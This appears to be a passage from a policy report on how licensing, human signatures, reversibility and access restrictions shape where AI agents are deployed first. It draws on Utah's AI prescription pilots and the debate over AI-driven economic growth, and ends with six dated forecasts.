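Even California's DMV collected less data once companies moved from testing to deployment. During testing, companies had to report mileage, crashes and the occasions when a car left autonomous mode. After deployment, they had to report only crashes to the DMV, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). The CPUC's quarterly reports now provide much of the missing data for paid rides.

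Texas and Arizona have no equivalent, but companies there must report serious crashes to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. Buckley and colleagues count nearly 2,000 reported crashes of automated vehicles from July 2021 to the end of 2025, more than 150 of them with injuries. NHTSA's order does not require companies to report their total mileage, and none of the companies interviewed would commit to fuller disclosure. A regulator in another state can learn how many times a company's cars crashed in Austin, but can't work out a crash rate unless the company publishes its mileage.

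## Where AI agents are likely to work first

The machine cases suggest five questions for forecasting which tasks companies will leave to AI agents first:

- Does the agent need prior permission?
- Must a named human sign for the result?
- Is a wrong action hard to undo?
- Is the result expensive for the buyer to check?
- Can a third party block the agent's access?

Each answer scores 0 for no, 1 for partly and 2 for yes, and a low total predicts an early start. Permission, signatures and access depend on someone's consent. How easily people can check and undo the work determines how good the agent must be before anyone will let it work unsupervised.

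The scores below are for an agent that works with nobody approving each action, in a typical American state.

| Task | Permission | Signature | Hard to undo | Costly to check | Blocked access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software maintenance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Internal bookkeeping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Prescription renewal | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Court filing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

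Software maintenance here means fixing bugs in an online shop's own code. Developers don't need a license to do this work, and they can restore the previous version. Checking scores 1 because tests catch only some mistakes. Volunteer open-source developers kept only 44% of the code their agents produced, according to a study cited in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

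The bookkeeping agent records a private company's sales and purchases and matches them to its bank statements, but does not make payments. An accountant can correct a mistake with another entry. The bank balance provides an easy check on the total, but it won't reveal a purchase recorded in the wrong category. The bank or the supplier of the accounting software could refuse the agent access, as Amazon did with Perplexity's agent. If the agent also paid the bills, its "hard to undo" score would rise to 2 and its total score to 4.

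In most states, a licensed prescriber must authorise prescription renewals. A doctor can cancel a mistaken renewal, but the patient may already have taken some of the pills. Checking a renewal takes a doctor less time than a consultation, and a pharmacist can refuse to fill it.

For the court filing, the agent writes and files a client's answer to a lawsuit. A lawyer must sign it, or the client if there is no lawyer, and the court can reject it. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes legal services as "credence goods", whose quality is hard to judge even afterwards because a case depends on many small decisions. The paper also says it is unclear how the ban on unauthorised legal practice applies to AI tools, so a 2 for permission may be slightly high.

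### Changing the answers

Changing one answer can reverse the order of the two easiest tasks. If the code runs a medical device, a significant change may need another FDA submission. Software maintenance then scores 2 for permission and 3 in total, which puts it behind bookkeeping.

If a state no longer required permission or a signature for renewals and court filings, their totals would fall to 3 and 5, but they would still come third and fourth. Lawmakers tend to license work in which mistakes are hard to detect or reverse, so the answers to the five questions are usually correlated. The score could therefore predict the right order even if the law had no effect on it.

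The score also leaves out whether the agent can do the job. Running an office vending machine needs no licence, and the owner can see the losses in the accounts, but when Anthropic had an agent run one, it gave away a PlayStation. Adding up points also understates a flat ban, since AI therapy can't start in Illinois however well it scores on the other four questions. A forecaster should first exclude tasks that agents can't yet do or that the law forbids outright, then use the score to rank the rest.

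### What happened to Utah's prescriptions

Utah waived its licensing rule for Doctronic's AI prescription renewals in January 2026, but according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, doctors were still reviewing the system's work after the first five months of results. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals in 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them.

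Those doctors may have wanted only a blood test first, and the sample was small. But a company with these results has reason to keep its reviewers for a while, whatever the state allows. The figures weaken the earlier conclusion that renewals were "permission bound". Slow demand may also have kept some drug classes from reaching the required 250 reviews.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. It complained that the state had not consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

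In autumn 2026, Utah let the start-up Nolla Health use AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a sample once a week. Even if the first 100 cases produce no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 3%.

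Nolla's task is easy by the standards of prescribing. The system offers only topical treatments, excludes severe acne and chooses from a list approved in advance. Patients can see whether a cream works and can stop using it, so mistakes are fairly easy to notice and reverse. Because the work still needs a licence, it is a useful test of whether licensing holds such services back. If they spread quickly wherever states allow them, it did.

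Neither company has a permanent licence for its AI. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that Utah promised in Doctronic's contract not to enforce its rules on professional conduct as long as the company met safety and privacy conditions. A state can't waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs FDA review. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in renewals, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

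### Where agents differ from machines

A company can offer an AI agent in every state on the day it launches, whereas a driverless truck from Texas can't enter California until that state allows it. Enforcement may then come only after the agent's launch, even if the law formally requires permission first. Curl and colleagues recount the history of LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online. Customers in Missouri sued it in 2011 for practising law without a licence, and it paid them and changed its business there. The North Carolina State Bar imposed conditions in 2015, trademark lawyers in California sued in 2017, and a customer in New Jersey sued in 2024. A permit system would have required LegalZoom to settle these legal questions before it sold anything. Because it faced lawsuits instead, it could start selling first, though a smaller company might not have survived them.

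People won't necessarily use AI agents as soon as they are available. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) points out that people need time to change their habits and learn a new product's risks, even if the product is free. Office routines may therefore delay agents as much as national borders delayed drones, even though borders will delay agents less.

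One improved AI model can bring forward the capability date in many fields at once, unlike a better haul truck. Legal and recruiting staff at OpenAI, for instance, started using Codex within the same few months. If this happened across the economy, regulators in many fields would face a rush of applications at the same time, and permission gaps could open even if no rule became stricter. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a more staggered pattern, because much of what organisations know is unwritten and each sector has to learn by trying.

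Use by individuals is also hard to measure. Nobody can count the people who ask a chatbot to draft an answer to a debt lawsuit and then sign it themselves, whereas Texas can count its registered robotaxis. Many defendants need help. According to Curl and colleagues, more than 70% of defendants in debt cases lose because they never respond. New York offers a tick-box form, but it includes the option to invoke "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. A company that sold an agent to explain the form might be practising law illegally, but a defendant is free to ask a general chatbot about it. The law can thus shift AI use from professional firms to their would-be customers, whose use regulators and studies of business software will miss.

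Compulsory disclosure may not solve this. In March 2025 New York added a box to its mass-layoff notices for companies to tick if AI was a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor report that none of the more than 160 companies that filed in the first full year ticked it, and only one had done so by late May 2026. They treat this as evidence that AI caused few layoffs, if the filings are accurate. But companies may have chosen to leave the box empty even when AI was a cause.

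A human signature costs much less than a safety driver in every truck. A doctor who spends two minutes on each prescription renewal can sign 240 in an eight-hour day, and one who spends ten seconds can sign 2,880. At that speed the doctor catches few errors, and the signature mainly determines whom the patient can sue, without limiting the number of renewals.

Careful review is tiring, so reviewers are tempted to sign quickly. The software developer Simon Willison says supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. Narayanan and Kapoor think badly supervised agents are still unusual, but they say one of the most critical gaps in the data is the inability to detect a rise in their use for high-stakes work. If quick approval becomes normal, signatures will cause less delay and more risk than a score of 2 implies.

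### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, much as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign the whole factory layout. Safety concerns slow adoption further in work where errors have serious consequences. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand testing only a little at a time.

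Narayanan and Kapoor see law as one of several things that slow the adoption of AI agents, and they consider it useful. They argue that societies can choose to keep humans accountable through norms, law and policy even if the technical barriers disappear.

In 2025 they wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared to be modest, but their later *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* accepts that agents now write most of the code. It cites a study of 100,000 developers whose agents increased the lines of code they wrote eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%. People still had to decide what to build and answer for the result. Counting releases may miss improvements in their size or quality, but the gap is large, and licensing can't explain it because software has few legal barriers. Abolishing a profession's licence would therefore not be enough to automate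 the profession.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said the framework holds unless some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. In an interview quoted by Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he also said he expects AI to do every task that people can specify precisely. Renewing a prescription under a written guideline can be specified fairly precisely, so if he is right, the law may soon be the main reason a doctor still does it.

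In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) replies that the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human ability. Theahura sees no reason why it won't, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing any job and train models on the recordings. If it does, theahura argues, it is almost a tautology that no jobs will be left for humans. This overlooks jobs that the law reserves for people, since a rule requiring a licensed prescriber still applies when an AI becomes better at prescribing. In the model from the first section, greater capability makes permission more likely to be the later of the two dates. The law could therefore matter more for agents in future than it did for most of the machines.

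### Erdil and Besiroglu on explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) think regulation is unlikely to prevent AI from transforming the economy through explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by 30% or more a year. They agree that governments could restrict large training runs, limit the use of copyrighted data, or require human supervision in places such as courtrooms and hospitals. But the economic and military rewards would give countries strong reasons to permit AI, and cheaper computing and better algorithms would make a ban on development harder to enforce over time. They therefore expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, more than the regulation of nuclear power stations.

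Their paper also contains a simple formula that shows how much a legal requirement for human work could matter. Let *f* be the share of tasks that people must still do, and let *ρ* be a negative number that is further below zero the less one task can substitute for another. If AI can do unlimited amounts of everything else, total output rises by a factor of

*f*^((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)

Output rises 100-fold with *f* at 10% and *ρ* at −1, but only eightfold with *f* at 25% and *ρ* at −2. Erdil and Besiroglu think it plausible that the second pair of values would block explosive growth, though they apply it to tasks that people can't trust AI to do. The formula works the same way if the law keeps people in those tasks. A law that reserves a small but indispensable part of every job could therefore slow growth more than a ban in one profession.

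Legal delays could also slow growth. At 30% a year, output takes about 17 and a half years to rise 100-fold. If laws stretched that rise over 30 years, growth would average about 17% a year, which is extraordinary but not explosive by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition. They accept this in principle but doubt that countries could hold AI back for several decades. They also note that automating the last few tasks adds the most output, so growth could still pass 30% as automation nears completion.

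Erdil and Besiroglu's historical example is less convincing. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but smugglers took both abroad and the government eventually gave up. Those laws tried to keep inventions from foreigners, whereas licensing rules control what people do at home, where the state can inspect and fine them. California's tractor rule has survived since 1977, even though companies can operate freely in every other state. But tractors never offered rewards on the scale that Erdil and Besiroglu have in mind, so neither example shows how a government would act if refusing AI meant giving up most of its possible income.

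### Will competition erode the rules?

Competition between governments is an important part of Erdil and Besiroglu's case, and politicians often describe AI as such a competition. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins." American states also compete. Arizona courted Uber when California revoked the registrations of Uber's cars, and Utah now attracts companies that want to automate prescriptions. After Europe tightened its rules for medical devices, some devices launched elsewhere first instead, and Europe has since postponed its requirements for high-risk AI.

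But governments have also added rules while competing. Illinois and Nevada restricted AI therapy in the same summer. Texas used to allow driverless cars by default, but now requires an authorisation that it can revoke. California kept its permit requirement for driverless cars and still has most of Waymo's fleet.

Competition between states will probably weaken rules on developing and testing AI sooner than rules on serving local clients, patients and defendants. A company can move its engineers and test cars to another state, so a state with strict testing rules may lose jobs. But patients who want therapy in Illinois mostly stay there, so the state loses little investment by protecting them from chatbots.

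A permissive state can also influence others without competing with them, by producing good evidence. Utah plans to publish its results for other states and federal regulators to use, according to Medical Economics (2026).

### Six predictions

These forecasts are this report's own inferences as of December 2026, and the probabilities are rough judgements.

1. By 5 October 2027, when Nolla's programme ends, its doctors will be checking only a weekly sample of prescriptions (50%). The programme needs just 600 patients to get that far and the treatments are mild, but Doctronic's slow start suggests caution. The forecast fails if the programme closes early or doctors are still reviewing cases every day.

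2. By 31 December 2027, a state other than Utah will have let an AI system issue or renew prescriptions without a clinician approving each one first (55%). Utah has approved several companies and the FDA has held back, while doctors' objections and the 9% disagreement rate count against it. The forecast fails if no other state has given such permission by then.

3. Between Anthropic's 2026 figures and its first comparable figures for late 2027, finance's share of agents' tool calls will rise by more percentage points than law's (75%). Bookkeeping scores 2 and court filing 9, and finance starts from a larger base. An equal or larger gain for law would refute the forecast, and it lapses if Anthropic publishes no comparable data.

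4. By 31 December 2027, the FDA will have authorised at least one device that uses generative AI (65%). The agency is already working out how to review such devices, and Harrison.ai has a breakthrough designation for software that drafts radiology reports. The forecast fails if the FDA confirms that it has still authorised none.

5. No American court will accept filings in contested civil cases without the signature of a lawyer or litigant before the end of 2028 (95%). A signature costs little and gives the judge someone to punish for invented cases, so courts have almost no reason to drop it. A single court rule or sandbox that removes the requirement would refute this.

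6. No federal appeals court will rule by the end of 2027 that a customer's consent is enough to let an agent into an account after the website has refused it (80%). The 2016 Facebook ruling points the other way, although the appeals court's decision to put the order against Perplexity on hold leaves some doubt. A ruling for Perplexity on that ground would refute the forecast.

The two forecasts about prescriptions will probably both be right or both be wrong, because one well-publicised injury in Utah could stop Nolla's programme and discourage every other state from starting its own.
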